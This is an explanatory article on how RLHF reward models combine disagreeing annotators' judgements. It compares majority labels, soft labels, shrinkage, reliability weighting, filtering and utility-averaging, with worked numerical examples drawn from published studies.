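# How reward models should combine ratings from people who disagree

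## How many people's judgements become one reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of adapting a language model to what people want from it. Annotators, or raters, compare or rate the model's responses, and a reward model learns to reproduce their judgements by giving each response a single score. Developers then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that score highly. A project may employ anything from a few dozen annotators to a thousand, and they often disagree about what the score should be.

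The disagreements can be quite ordinary. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched two public datasets for cases where annotators preferred different responses to the same prompt. One prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One response gives a numbered list of factors to consider in 356 words, while the other is 53 words long and begins by saying that the choice depends on the individual's personal preference. If three out of five people prefer the long answer, perhaps it should score well above the short one because it won, or perhaps the two should score almost the same because it won by only one vote. Or perhaps no single number is adequate, because some people want the list and others want the short reply.

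### From judgements to a trained policy

The first step is to collect judgements. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed annotators four continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best. They had first tried ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them, partly because two good annotators would often use the scale differently and partly because scores drifted as annotators got used to a changing policy. In OpenAI's later *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which gave between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

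The next step is fitting the reward model. For comparisons the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin, Δ for short. A margin of 0 means an even chance, a margin of 1 about 73%, a margin of 2 about 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all comparisons:

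loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

Only margins enter it. Adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing, as Wang, Dong and colleagues point out in *HelpSteer2* (2024), so a Bradley–Terry score of 3 on one prompt tells us nothing when set beside a 3 on another. Their own reward model learns from ratings instead. Annotators rate each response from 1 to 5, and training minimises the squared error between the predicted score r and the rating y:

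loss = (r − y)²

With n ratings of the same response, the total splits into two parts, where ȳ is the average rating:

Σ(r − yᵢ)² = n(r − ȳ)² + Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The second part measures how much the raters disagree. It does not contain the score r, so it has no effect on training, and the loss is lowest when r equals the average rating. Ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5, 5, 3, 1, 1 therefore both lead to a score of 3.

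Last comes the policy. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe the two common methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score, leaving the policy itself as it was. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy through many small updates, so as to maximise

r(A) − β log[π(A) / π₀(A)]

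where π(A) is the probability that the policy now gives to response A, π₀(A) is the probability before this training began, and β sets the price of drifting away from the starting point. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Under PPO the size of a margin matters as well, because the policy trades it off against the penalty. With either method, whatever the annotators thought reaches the policy through one number per response.

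### Three ways to record a 3-to-2 split

The formulas above don't define the "winner" when five people have voted on the necklace answers and disagree. There are three usual ways to handle this. A majority label records the response most annotators preferred and discards the vote split. Another option is to make each vote a separate training example. A soft label uses the share of annotators who preferred a response, here 0.6, as the training target.

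| Record | What a 3-to-2 split becomes | Loss on the pair | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | one win for A | −log σ(Δ) | none; the loss keeps falling as Δ grows |
| Every vote | three wins for A, two for B | −3 log σ(Δ) − 2 log σ(−Δ) | 0.41 |
| Soft label | one example with target 0.6 | −0.6 log σ(Δ) − 0.4 log σ(−Δ) | 0.41 |

A majority label records 3-to-2 and 5-to-0 votes identically. If a reward model trained on one such pair alone, its loss would keep falling as the difference Δ between the two responses' scores grew. In practice, Δ stays limited because the same network has to score all the other pairs and because training is stopped early. If the 3-to-2 vote is recorded as a soft label or as five separate votes, the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 3/5, where σ is the logistic function, so Δ = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. These two methods differ only in how they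 weight pairs. Separate votes give a pair with five votes more weight than a pair with three, whereas soft labels count every pair once.

Training on a single vote per pair is, on average, equivalent to training on a soft label. Collecting just one vote was common early on. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, sent only 5% of their queries to five annotators. When a pair has several votes, Zhang and colleagues describe taking the majority as standard practice.

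The soft label gives a margin of 0.41 whether the vote was 3 to 2 or 300 to 200. This is closer to zero than the margin a majority label produces, but it is not a case of shrinkage or regression toward the mean. Shrinkage moves an estimate from its raw value toward a group average, and moves it further when the raw value is less reliable, so it would change the margin more for the smaller vote.

Even an accurate margin doesn't guarantee a policy that reflects the split between raters. The policy that maximises PPO's penalised score multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(Δ/β). With β = 0.1 and a margin Δ of 0.41, the factor is about 58. If the two necklace answers started out equally likely, the trained policy would write the long one almost every time, even though only 60% of raters preferred it. Best-of-n would always choose the long one over the other when both were among the samples.

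Real pipelines can be messier than any of the three. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators rated each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team averaged the three most similar votes and rounded the result to a whole number. They then dropped the 10% of pairs where those three votes spanned more than two points, and the 22% where the rounded average was zero. For example, if five annotators vote 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the three most similar votes are 2, 2 and 1, and their average rounds to 2. The pair enters training with the second response labelled "better" and no record that two of the five annotators preferred the first. If the three most similar votes are −1, −1 and 1, their average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped.

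These steps raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.489 to 0.878. Some rise was inevitable because the rule keeps the votes that agree.

### How often annotators disagree

Coste and colleagues give a typical agreement rate of 60 to 75% for the early literature, but the numbers behind that range do not all measure the same thing. The figure of about 60%, from Ziegler and colleagues, is how often two of the paper's authors picked the same response out of four, where guessing would give 25%. The annotators they hired agreed with one another only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

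Agreement was higher when people chose between two responses, where guessing gives 50%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72% agreement between annotators. The annotators who supplied training data for OpenAI's instruction-following models agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers.

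An agreement rate alone shows little about how disagreement is distributed across pairs of responses. If every pair divided annotators 83 to 17, two annotators drawn at random would agree about 72% of the time. They would also agree 72% of the time if 44% of pairs were unanimous and the other 56% split annotators evenly. A reward model should treat those two situations very differently.

Extra votes help somewhat. In the summarization work, taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from careless mistakes that cancel out. It is hard to judge how much room was left for improvement, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on the comparisons where the team measured it.

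### Three datasets with more than one opinion

Studying disagreement requires data that preserve it, and most of the evidence comes from three collections.

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts, with four annotations per pair. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two come from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* lists 227 annotators, while Zhang and colleagues list 189. Annotators could declare a tie or mark a slight or clear preference for one response. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on about 39% of pairs, which they define as pairs where annotators disagreed about the better response and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

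HelpSteer2, from the chip company NVIDIA, collects ratings from 1 to 5, which the files store as 0 to 4. Three people rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities, and two more rated it if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Each response had 3.41 raters on average, from a pool of about 1,000 people in the United States. The original release is a poor source for studying disagreement because Wang and colleagues kept only the three raters most in agreement for each response, then removed about 10% of the samples for remaining differences. In total, the filtering removed about half of the annotations, though they acknowledged that differences can stem from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences". Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations, including those the filter had removed. That version has about 12,000 pairs, and 24%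 of them show diverging preferences.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. The participants talked to 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing and scored the responses with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each slider position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. A pseudonymous identifier links each score to the rater's other scores and to a survey of their background and values. The sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

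Kirk and colleagues chose ratings, which Ziegler's team had abandoned, because ratings show strength of preference and can be converted into rankings, whereas rankings can't be converted into ratings. They accept that ratings are noisier within each person and harder to compare between people. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so two of them will almost never have scored the same response. Researchers can therefore use PRISM to learn how individual raters behave across many responses, but not how a large group disagrees about a single response.

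### Rater spread and sampling error

A split vote can reflect both rater spread and sampling error. Rater spread is the real variation in how people value the same response. Sampling error is the uncertainty in an estimated average that comes from having few ratings.

Suppose half of all users would give the long necklace answer a 5 and the other half a 1. The true average is 3, and the rater spread, measured by the standard deviation, is 2. The average of n randomly chosen raters has a standard error of 2/√n, which is 0.89 with five raters, 0.2 with a hundred and 0.02 with ten thousand. With ten thousand raters we know the average almost exactly, but the spread is still 2 because half the users would still give the answer a 1.

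A vote among a few people can easily differ from what most users prefer. If 60% of users prefer the long answer, a majority of five randomly chosen users will still favor the short one 32% of the time. A 3-to-2 vote for the long answer is consistent with about 15% to 95% of all users preferring it (an exact 95% confidence interval). A 300-to-200 vote narrows that range to roughly 56% to 64%, but 40% of the voters still prefer the short answer.

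The variation between raters in a dataset combines real differences with sampling noise. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a method for adjusting reward scores to individual raters, estimates the real variation by subtracting the average sampling variance from the observed variance. For example, if raters' estimated baselines had a variance of 150 and the average sampling variance was 50, the real variance would be about 100. This calculation requires knowing who gave each judgement, so it cannot be done with a pooled reward model, which is fitted to all annotators' data without that record.

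How much disagreement among annotators should affect the reward score depends on what their ratings are for. If the ratings are evidence about a matter of fact, disagreement mostly shows that someone has made a mistake, but if they express what different users want, the score should reflect the disagreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets Anthropic's early work as treating annotators' judgements as evidence, and notes that the company picked annotators for the sophistication of their conversations and did not screen them for agreement.

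Researchers have proposed four ways to handle disagreement between raters. Some would shrink the score toward an average when the votes behind it are few or inconsistent, because they think disagreement is largely noise. Others would maximize average utility, which is the mean across all users of how much each values a response. This measure includes strength of preference, whereas a Borda count uses only a response's average chance of winning a head-to-head vote. A third group would have the reward model predict the spread of opinion as well as the average, so that developers can see which responses divide people before they train a policy on them. A fourth group would replace the single score with separate scores for people, or groups of people, who disagree.

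## The case for treating disagreement as noise and shrinking toward the average

Suppose every response has one true quality, and each rating is a noisy measurement of it because raters misunderstand prompts, overlook factual errors and lose concentration. Split votes then come from these mistakes rather than different tastes, and the reward model should estimate the true quality. OpenAI's summarization work gives this view some support, since the combined answers of three annotators matched the researchers' choices more closely than individual answers did. If so, averages of only three to five ratings per response, as in HelpSteer2, vary more than the true qualities do.

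### How far to move a raw average

Suppose people rate responses from 1 to 5. True quality has mean μ and variance t² across responses, and ratings of the same response vary between raters with variance s². The average of n ratings of a response, ȳ, therefore differs from its true quality by a random error with variance s²/n.

Because of this error, raw averages have a variance of t² + s²/n, which is larger than the variance of true quality, t². With t² = 0.25, s² = 1 and three raters per response, the standard deviation is 0.5 for true quality but 0.76 for the averages. The responses with the highest averages tend to be both good and lucky in who rated them. A reward model that reproduced the raw averages would reward the policy partly for that luck.

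The remedy is to blend each average with the overall mean:

estimate = wȳ + (1 − w)μ

A large w lets in the raters' random error, which adds w²s²/n to the expected squared error. A small w ignores real differences in quality, which adds (1 − w)²t². The total is smallest when

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

If quality and rating errors both follow normal distributions, an appropriately weighted blend of a response's average rating and the overall average has the lowest expected squared error. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) uses the same kind of blend to set a reference level for rewards in reinforcement learning.

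Suppose the overall mean is 3.5, with t² = 0.25 and s² = 1 as before. Three raters give response A an average of 4.5, and ten raters give response B an average of 4.2. For A, w is 0.43 and the estimate is 3.5 + 0.43 × 1.0 = 3.93. For B, w is 0.71 and the estimate is 3.5 + 0.71 × 0.7 = 4.0. B now ranks above A despite its lower raw average, because ten ratings are better evidence than three.

The order flips here only because the two responses have different numbers of raters. If n and s² are the same for every response, shrinkage multiplies all margins by w and doesn't change the ranking. Best-of-n sampling would still pick the same response, but PPO would push the policy toward it less strongly.

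The argument holds even if quality doesn't follow a normal distribution. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) describes Stein's paradox, a result from the 1950s about estimating three or more averages at once. If the errors are normal with equal variance, a suitable amount of shrinkage toward a common point gives a lower expected total squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. This guarantee covers only the total, so if response A's true quality was 4.5, moving it to 3.93 made its estimate worse.

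It is usually better to shrink toward the mean for the same prompt, or for similar responses, than toward the overall mean, because some prompts are easier to answer well than others. A reward model probably does a rough version of this already, because one network has to fit thousands of responses and can't exactly match each average of a few ratings.

### What disagreement adds, and when it stops mattering

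When there are few ratings, the formula shrinks the scores of divisive responses more. On a 1-to-5 scale, s² is at most 4, which occurs when users are split evenly between 1 and 5. The table shows the weight on the raw average for this case and for s² = 1, with t² = 0.25 in both.

| Variance between raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s² = 1 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
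| s² = 4 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The extra caution is sensible with five raters. If a population is evenly divided between ratings of 1 and 5, its true average is 3, but a sample of five people will give four 5s and one 1 about 16% of the time, for an average of 4.2. Giving that sample average a weight of 0.24 lowers the estimate to 3.67, while a weight of 0.56 lowers it only to 3.89.

With a hundred raters, most of the shrinkage is gone, and with a thousand, almost none is left, even though users are as divided as before. Disagreement justifies shrinkage only because it increases sampling error, the s²/n in the formula. A developer who has plenty of ratings and still wants to score divisive responses lower needs a different reason, such as risk aversion, and a model that predicts the variance of opinion.

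Shrinkage doesn't reliably lower the scores of divisive responses. If the overall mean is 3.5 and five raters give a response an average of 3.0 with an s² of 4, the estimate rises to 3.38. For every response that scores below the mean, shrinkage rewards disagreement instead of penalizing it.

Five ratings are too few to measure how divisive a single response is, because with normally distributed ratings, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70% of the true variance. Developers would therefore have to estimate s² from many responses together. If they use one common value, they shrink the scores of contested and uncontested responses by the same proportion.

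### Shrinking the margin between two responses

Most preference data consist of votes between two responses, so shrinkage usually applies to the margin between them. A soft label of 90% implies a margin of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, compared with 0.41 for a soft label of 60%. Both calculations treat the observed share as the true share, however few people voted. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Judging with Confidence* that the variance of the observed share is inversely proportional to the number of annotators. For a true share of 60%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five votes and 2 points with 500.

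One simple way to shrink the share toward an even split is to add imaginary votes, say two for each response. With n real votes, this puts a weight of n/(n + 4) on the observed share and the rest on 50%.

| Vote | Raw margin | Shrunken share | Shrunken margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.41 | 56% | 0.22 |
| 300 to 200 | 0.41 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 79% | 1.30 |
| 5 to 0 | no finite value | 78% | 1.25 |

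The right number of imaginary votes depends on how much true shares vary between pairs, just as the weight on an average depends on t². Shrinking can change the policy a lot. With β = 0.1 in PPO, training multiplies the favored response's starting odds by about 58 when the margin is 0.41, but by about 9 when the margin is shrunk to 0.22.

Explicit shrinkage may matter less when the training set is large and varied. Li and colleagues trained language models to predict the share of people who would prefer each of two responses. They compared collecting ten labels for each of 5,000 prompts with collecting one label for each of 50,000 prompts. With Google's Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error of the predicted shares was 0.097 with ten labels per prompt and 0.076 with one. The noise in single votes apparently averaged out across prompts. But the single-label model learned by reinforcement learning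 and the other by imitation, so the difference in error may not be due to the labels alone. The labels also came from one AI model playing randomly chosen personas.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, adjust margins in a different way. They had a language model, Llama-3 70B, vote ten times on each pair in existing datasets and turned the votes into a required margin m. If k of the n votes favor one of the responses,

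m = |k − n/2| / (n/2)

loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

The winner is still the one in the original dataset. A 10-to-0 vote gives m = 1, an 8-to-2 vote gives 0.6, and an even split gives 0. The reward model therefore has to separate the responses further when more of the votes agree.

Padmakumar and colleagues call this regularization, but it isn't shrinkage. When m = 0, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss for a single winner, so it keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards grows, even if the votes were evenly split. The method makes the gap larger for uncontested pairs relative to contested ones, but it doesn't give contested pairs a target gap near zero. m also doesn't depend on the number of votes, so splits of 3 to 2 and 300 to 200 give the same value.

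In a test of the method, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. For the 106 pairs whose prompts had more than one correct answer, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For the 44 with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The biggest gain was on 25 pairs from PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, but with so few pairs, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The correlation fell slightly on two of the other five datasets. The direction of the effect is encouraging, but the estimates are three people's guesses about what others would prefer, and the training votes came from repeatedly sampling one model.

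### Turning near-equal scores into ties

Shrinkage makes a small margin smaller, but a policy can still exploit whatever is left. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, set small margins to zero. They argue that many prompts have several equally good answers. If a prompt asks for a 2019 Wimbledon winner, the women's singles champion is as good an answer as one of the men's doubles champions. They attribute any average preference between two such answers to personal context, interpretation or bias. Reward models learn these preferences anyway, and the policy then learns to optimize for them.

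The method works on a trained reward model. It scores each response four times, switching off a random 2% or so of the network's units each time, and estimates the score's uncertainty from how much the four results vary. It then calculates the probability that two responses' scores are within a chosen distance of each other, and groups responses so that every pair in a group clears a threshold of 60% or 80%. Each response's new score is the rank of its group. Responses in the same group therefore get equal scores, so the reward doesn't push PPO to change their relative odds.

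On prompts with several correct answers, four reward models gave nearly equal scores to only 35 to 45% of pairs of equally good responses before grouping. Grouping raised this to between 50 and 79%. But the models then correctly separated good responses from bad ones in 83 to 97% of pairs, down from 93 to 99%.

They also used the scores to train policies, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B. With the reward model ArmoRM and a strong penalty for drifting from the starting policy, accuracy on an instruction-following test was 80% with grouped scores and 60% with raw ones. With another reward model, GRM, and a weak penalty, grouping raised accuracy from 43.5% to 63%, but the policy had scored 77.5% before this training, so grouping only limited the damage. Viswanathan and colleagues report no significant losses in 24 comparisons. In one of them, the score on a mathematics test fell from 52% to 33%,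 but the three grouped runs varied too much for the difference to be significant.

This method uses the network's uncertainty, which is not directly connected to how much raters disagree. After learning from thousands of split votes, a reward model could predict a margin of 0.41 between the two necklace answers with very little uncertainty, and the method might then keep them separate. It could also group two responses that people disagree about strongly, if their average scores are close.

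### Giving reliable raters more weight

So far every rater has counted equally, but if ratings measure a true quality, some raters will be more accurate than others, and their votes should count for more. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method for this in 1979. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to votes on language-model responses.

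The method assumes that each pair has a true label, which can be A, B or a tie. It starts with a rough guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate how often each annotator gives each answer for each true label. It uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each pair, then uses the new probabilities to re-estimate the rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

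Weighting votes by annotators' accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose responses A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes. Three annotators who are right 60% of the time vote for A, and two who are right 90% of the time vote for B. The votes for A multiply its odds by (0.6/0.4)³, or 3.4, while the votes for B multiply its odds by (0.9/0.1)², or 81. The probability that B is better is therefore 96%.

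Huang and colleagues then drop the pairs that come out as ties and weight the rest in training by how much reliable annotators agree. An even split gets a weight of one half, and a unanimous vote gets close to 1 under suitable settings. A lower weight reduces a pair's influence on training but not its target margin.

Dawid and Skene's method works well when there is a true label to find. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tests it on product classification with three to seven simulated votes per item. It beat majority voting by 6 to 7 percentage points, or by 3 to 3.5 points when no simulated annotator was adversarial. These gains are substantial, but the simulation generated each vote as a more or less accurate copy of a correct answer.

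Preference votes may not have a correct answer to copy. The method judges annotators by their agreement with an estimated truth that comes largely from other annotators. Someone who consistently prefers short answers in a group that mostly likes long ones will therefore look unreliable. The problem is starker in a model from Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, which gives each worker a competence c between −1 and 1:

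P(worker prefers A to B) = σ(c × [r(A) − r(B)])

A c of 1 describes an ideal annotator, 0 someone who clicks at random, and −1 an adversary. When c is negative, the model counts the worker's votes in reverse. If it assigns −1 to the worker who prefers short answers, each of their votes for a short answer becomes evidence that the long one is better. An adversary and a worker with the opposite taste produce identical votes, so the model can't separate them.

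Other versions assign a reliability to each comparison. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means the vote reflects the true preference and one half means it carries no information, as with a genuine tie. The paper acknowledges that with a separate weight for every comparison, the method can identify the true preferences only if most comparisons are reliable. That assumption is reasonable when the problem is careless clicking, but much stronger when the public is evenly split on a question.

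### Leaving contested pairs out

A blunter approach is to remove the pairs that raters disagree on most, as NVIDIA's team did with HelpSteer2. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument for this. Let p be the share of people who prefer the recorded winner, and Δ the margin. The standard loss treats the winner as everyone's choice, which introduces an error of (1 − p)|Δ| relative to the loss based on the true share. For the same margin, this error is four times as large when p is 60% as when it is 90%. Collecting more votes would reduce the error, but Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating p to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence can take up to 97 votes per pair.

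The argument is weaker than it looks when each pair has one vote from a randomly chosen person. Sometimes that person sides with the minority, so the errors go in both directions and tend to cancel out over many pairs. Filtering can reduce the random variation in the training signal, which is again sampling error.

Lin and colleagues first trained a reward model on all their data, then kept the pairs with the largest margins and trained a new one. They scored the resulting policies by how often GPT-4 chose their responses over the preferred responses in the dataset. A Llama-2-7B policy won 80% of these comparisons with the full data and 90% with the top 60% of pairs. A Mistral-7B policy won 64% with the full data and 75% with the top half. These are the best results from several filtering levels, so they make the method look a little better than it is, although filtering beat random removal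 at nearly every level. Keeping less than about half the data made the policies worse, so at least some of the discarded pairs were useful. Lin and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned an oversimplified preference by then.

Filtering also tends to increase margins, whereas shrinkage reduces them. The filtered reward models were about as accurate on test pairs as the unfiltered ones, but their margins implied higher confidence. Because the dataset had only one label per pair, the team had to use the first reward model's margins to identify contested pairs, but a small margin might mean either that people disagree strongly about two responses or that the responses are nearly identical.

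### Shrinking each rater's use of the scale

Raj's method, PEBS, applies shrinkage to raters and leaves the reward model as it is. It addresses a specific kind of disagreement: two people can like a response equally and still give it 60 and 85 out of 100, because one rates more generously. The method has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that turns the reward model's score into that person's rating: rating = a × score + b. The slope a describes how strongly their ratings respond to the score, and the offset b describes how generous they are overall.
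3. Estimate the real variance of slopes and offsets between raters, with sampling error taken out.
4. Move each rater's slope and offset toward the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is the real variance divided by the sum of the real variance and that rater's sampling variance.

The last step applies the formula for w to raters' scale use instead of the quality of responses. On PRISM, Raj estimates that the real variance of the offsets is 115.7 and that the leftover variation in ratings has a standard deviation of 23.5 points. An offset based on six ratings then gets a weight of 0.56, and one based on 30 ratings gets 0.86. If two raters both seem to be 20 points more generous than average, PEBS reduces that estimate to 11 points for the rater with six ratings and 17 points for the rater with 30.

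Raj tested how well each approach predicted held-out ratings from 1,394 PRISM participants. The errors below are root mean squared errors on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater, not shrunk | 23.73 |
| A separate line for each rater, shrunk (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.6% compared with the single line. Separate lines account for 1.79 points of the improvement and shrinkage for 0.40, so most of the benefit comes from knowing who gave which rating. Shrinkage matters more for raters with little data. PEBS beats the single line once a rater has given five ratings, while unshrunk lines need about 20 to match it. In a harder test, where PEBS had to predict ratings from conversations it hadn't used, the overall improvement fell to 5.9%.

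PEBS did not change how often the model correctly predicted which of two responses a rater would prefer, which was 68.34% with or without shrinkage. A straight line with a positive slope never changes the order of the scores, so PEBS cannot change these predictions for any rater whose slope is positive. One rater of the 1,394 had a slightly negative slope, which didn't affect the result. PEBS can learn that a rater marks harshly, but if the reward model scores the long necklace answer higher, PEBS will predict that every rater with a positive slope prefers it.

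In another test, PEBS made predictions much worse for two of four reward models. The test used the five qualities rated in HelpSteer2, such as coherence and verbosity, in place of raters, and Raj trained the reward models to predict coherence alone. PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% with a Phi-3 model. Among the three models with Llama-style architectures, it gave an uncertain 20% improvement with Mistral-Small-22B, but made the error about 2.7 times as large with Llama-3-8B and 2.1 times as large with Yi-1.5-34B. The two models that got worse had given nearly the same score to almost everything, which may explain the failures, though Raj doesn't claim to have shown the cause. Because the test used qualities instead of people, it is weak evidence about how PEBS treats human raters, but it does show that the correction can do harm when the underlying scores are poor.

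The formula's accuracy also depends on the kind of data. Raj's calculation predicted an 18% improvement on MultiPref, where annotators chose between ordered categories instead of using a continuous scale, but the actual improvement was 0.5%. The evidence for PEBS comes from a single-author workshop paper, so it needs independent replication.

Even on PRISM, shrinkage made predictions worse for 28% of raters, while improving them for 72%. It moves predictions furthest toward the population average for raters with few ratings, so if people from underrepresented groups tend to give fewer ratings, it will erase more of what is distinctive about them. Raj recommends checking the effect on minority raters separately wherever unusual ratings matter.

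## The case for maximising average utility rather than counting votes

Shrinkage treats an unusual rating as a likely mistake and pulls it toward the average. If the rating accurately reports what someone wants, this discards information about a real user. People who want to maximise average utility think much of the disagreement between raters reflects real differences in what they want. Because one policy has to serve everyone, these people want it to favour the response that users value most on average, even if most users would prefer a different one.

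*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates the problem with counting votes using a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find helpful. Most of them have high incomes, so they prefer other content to responses that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. Most users gain a little, but low-income students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford college.

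If 80% of the customers have high incomes, mentioning the grant will probably lose the vote, however much it matters to the other 20%. But mentioning it raises average utility if a low-income student gains more than four times what a high-income student loses. Averaging wouldn't correct the company's choice of whom to ask, though. If low-income students are 20% of its customers but 40% of the students it hopes to reach, they would still get half the weight they should.

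### Why the average and not some other rule

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) divides users into types with different reward functions and looks for the best single policy. Developers need a single policy when they can't tell which type of user is asking. They may also want one when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

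The argument for the average depends on what comparisons can reveal. A user's votes depend only on the differences between their scores, so adding the same amount to all their scores changes no votes. A rule for combining users' scores should therefore give the same ranking whatever amount is added to each user's scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the users' scores meet this requirement.

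For example, one user values response A at 1 and B at 2, and another values A at 4 and B at 0. A rule that judges each response by its least satisfied user picks A by 1 to 0, and a rule that multiplies the two users' scores picks A by 4 to 0. If 10 is added to both of the second user's scores, neither user's vote changes, but the first rule now picks B by 2 to 1, and the second picks B by 20 to 14. The average favors A by 1.5 before and after the change.

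This is a good argument against the other rules when comparisons are the only evidence. It is weaker if people rate responses on a scale where a 1 means the same thing to everyone. Those ratings show how much each person likes a response, which comparisons don't, so a developer could reasonably consider how badly off the least satisfied user is.

The proof also allows some users to count for more than others. Shirali and colleagues weight everyone equally because they think unequal weights need a strong justification. But they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight, and call the choice a social and policy question. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) adopts the same target for a different reason. It cites the economist John Harsanyi, who showed in 1955 that if individuals and society both rank risky prospects consistently, and society is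 indifferent whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

### A minority with strong preferences

A pooled reward model trained on votes can miss this target even with unlimited data. In an example adapted from Aouad and colleagues, 70% of users slightly prefer B and 30% strongly prefer A. Each user votes according to the Bradley–Terry model, so users with weak preferences often vote for the option they like less.

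| Users | Value of A minus value of B | Chance of voting for A |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −1 | 26.9% |
| 30% | +4 | 98.2% |
| Everyone, on average | +0.5 | 48.3% |

Average utility favors A by 0.5, since 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. But A wins only 48.3% of the votes, so the pooled model gives it a margin of −0.07 and ranks B first. If both responses start out equally likely and PPO uses β = 0.1, the trained policy writes A about a third of the time, whereas with the correct margin of 0.5 it would write A more than 99% of the time.

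Stronger preferences barely increase the minority's effect on the vote. If the minority valued A above B by 100 instead of 4, the average would favor A by 29.3, but A's share of the vote would rise only to 48.8%, because people who already vote for A 98% of the time can't vote for it much more often. Picking B can therefore lose an arbitrarily large amount of average utility.

### Why pooled votes produce a Borda count

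Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is not shown to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or income, or the instructions they were following. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled judgements with hidden context scores response a above response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count, which is its average chance of winning against the other responses.

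The reason is visible in the training loss. At its lowest point, raising or lowering any one score slightly makes no difference, and for each response a this requires

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The left side is the win rate the model predicts for a, which is always higher for responses with higher scores. The right side is a's Borda count. The scores and the Borda counts therefore put the responses in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to keep them finite, which doesn't affect the order.

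The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any response any score, and a dataset that compares every pair of responses equally often. Real datasets often have only two responses per prompt. In that case the Borda count is each response's share of the vote, and any ranking beyond those two responses depends on how the network generalizes from other prompts.

If users always vote for the response they value more, a response's Borda count is also the share of responses that a user likes less than it, averaged over users. A low-income student who ranks the Pell Grant answer first therefore adds the same amount to its count whether that answer is slightly better than the next one or determines if they go to college.

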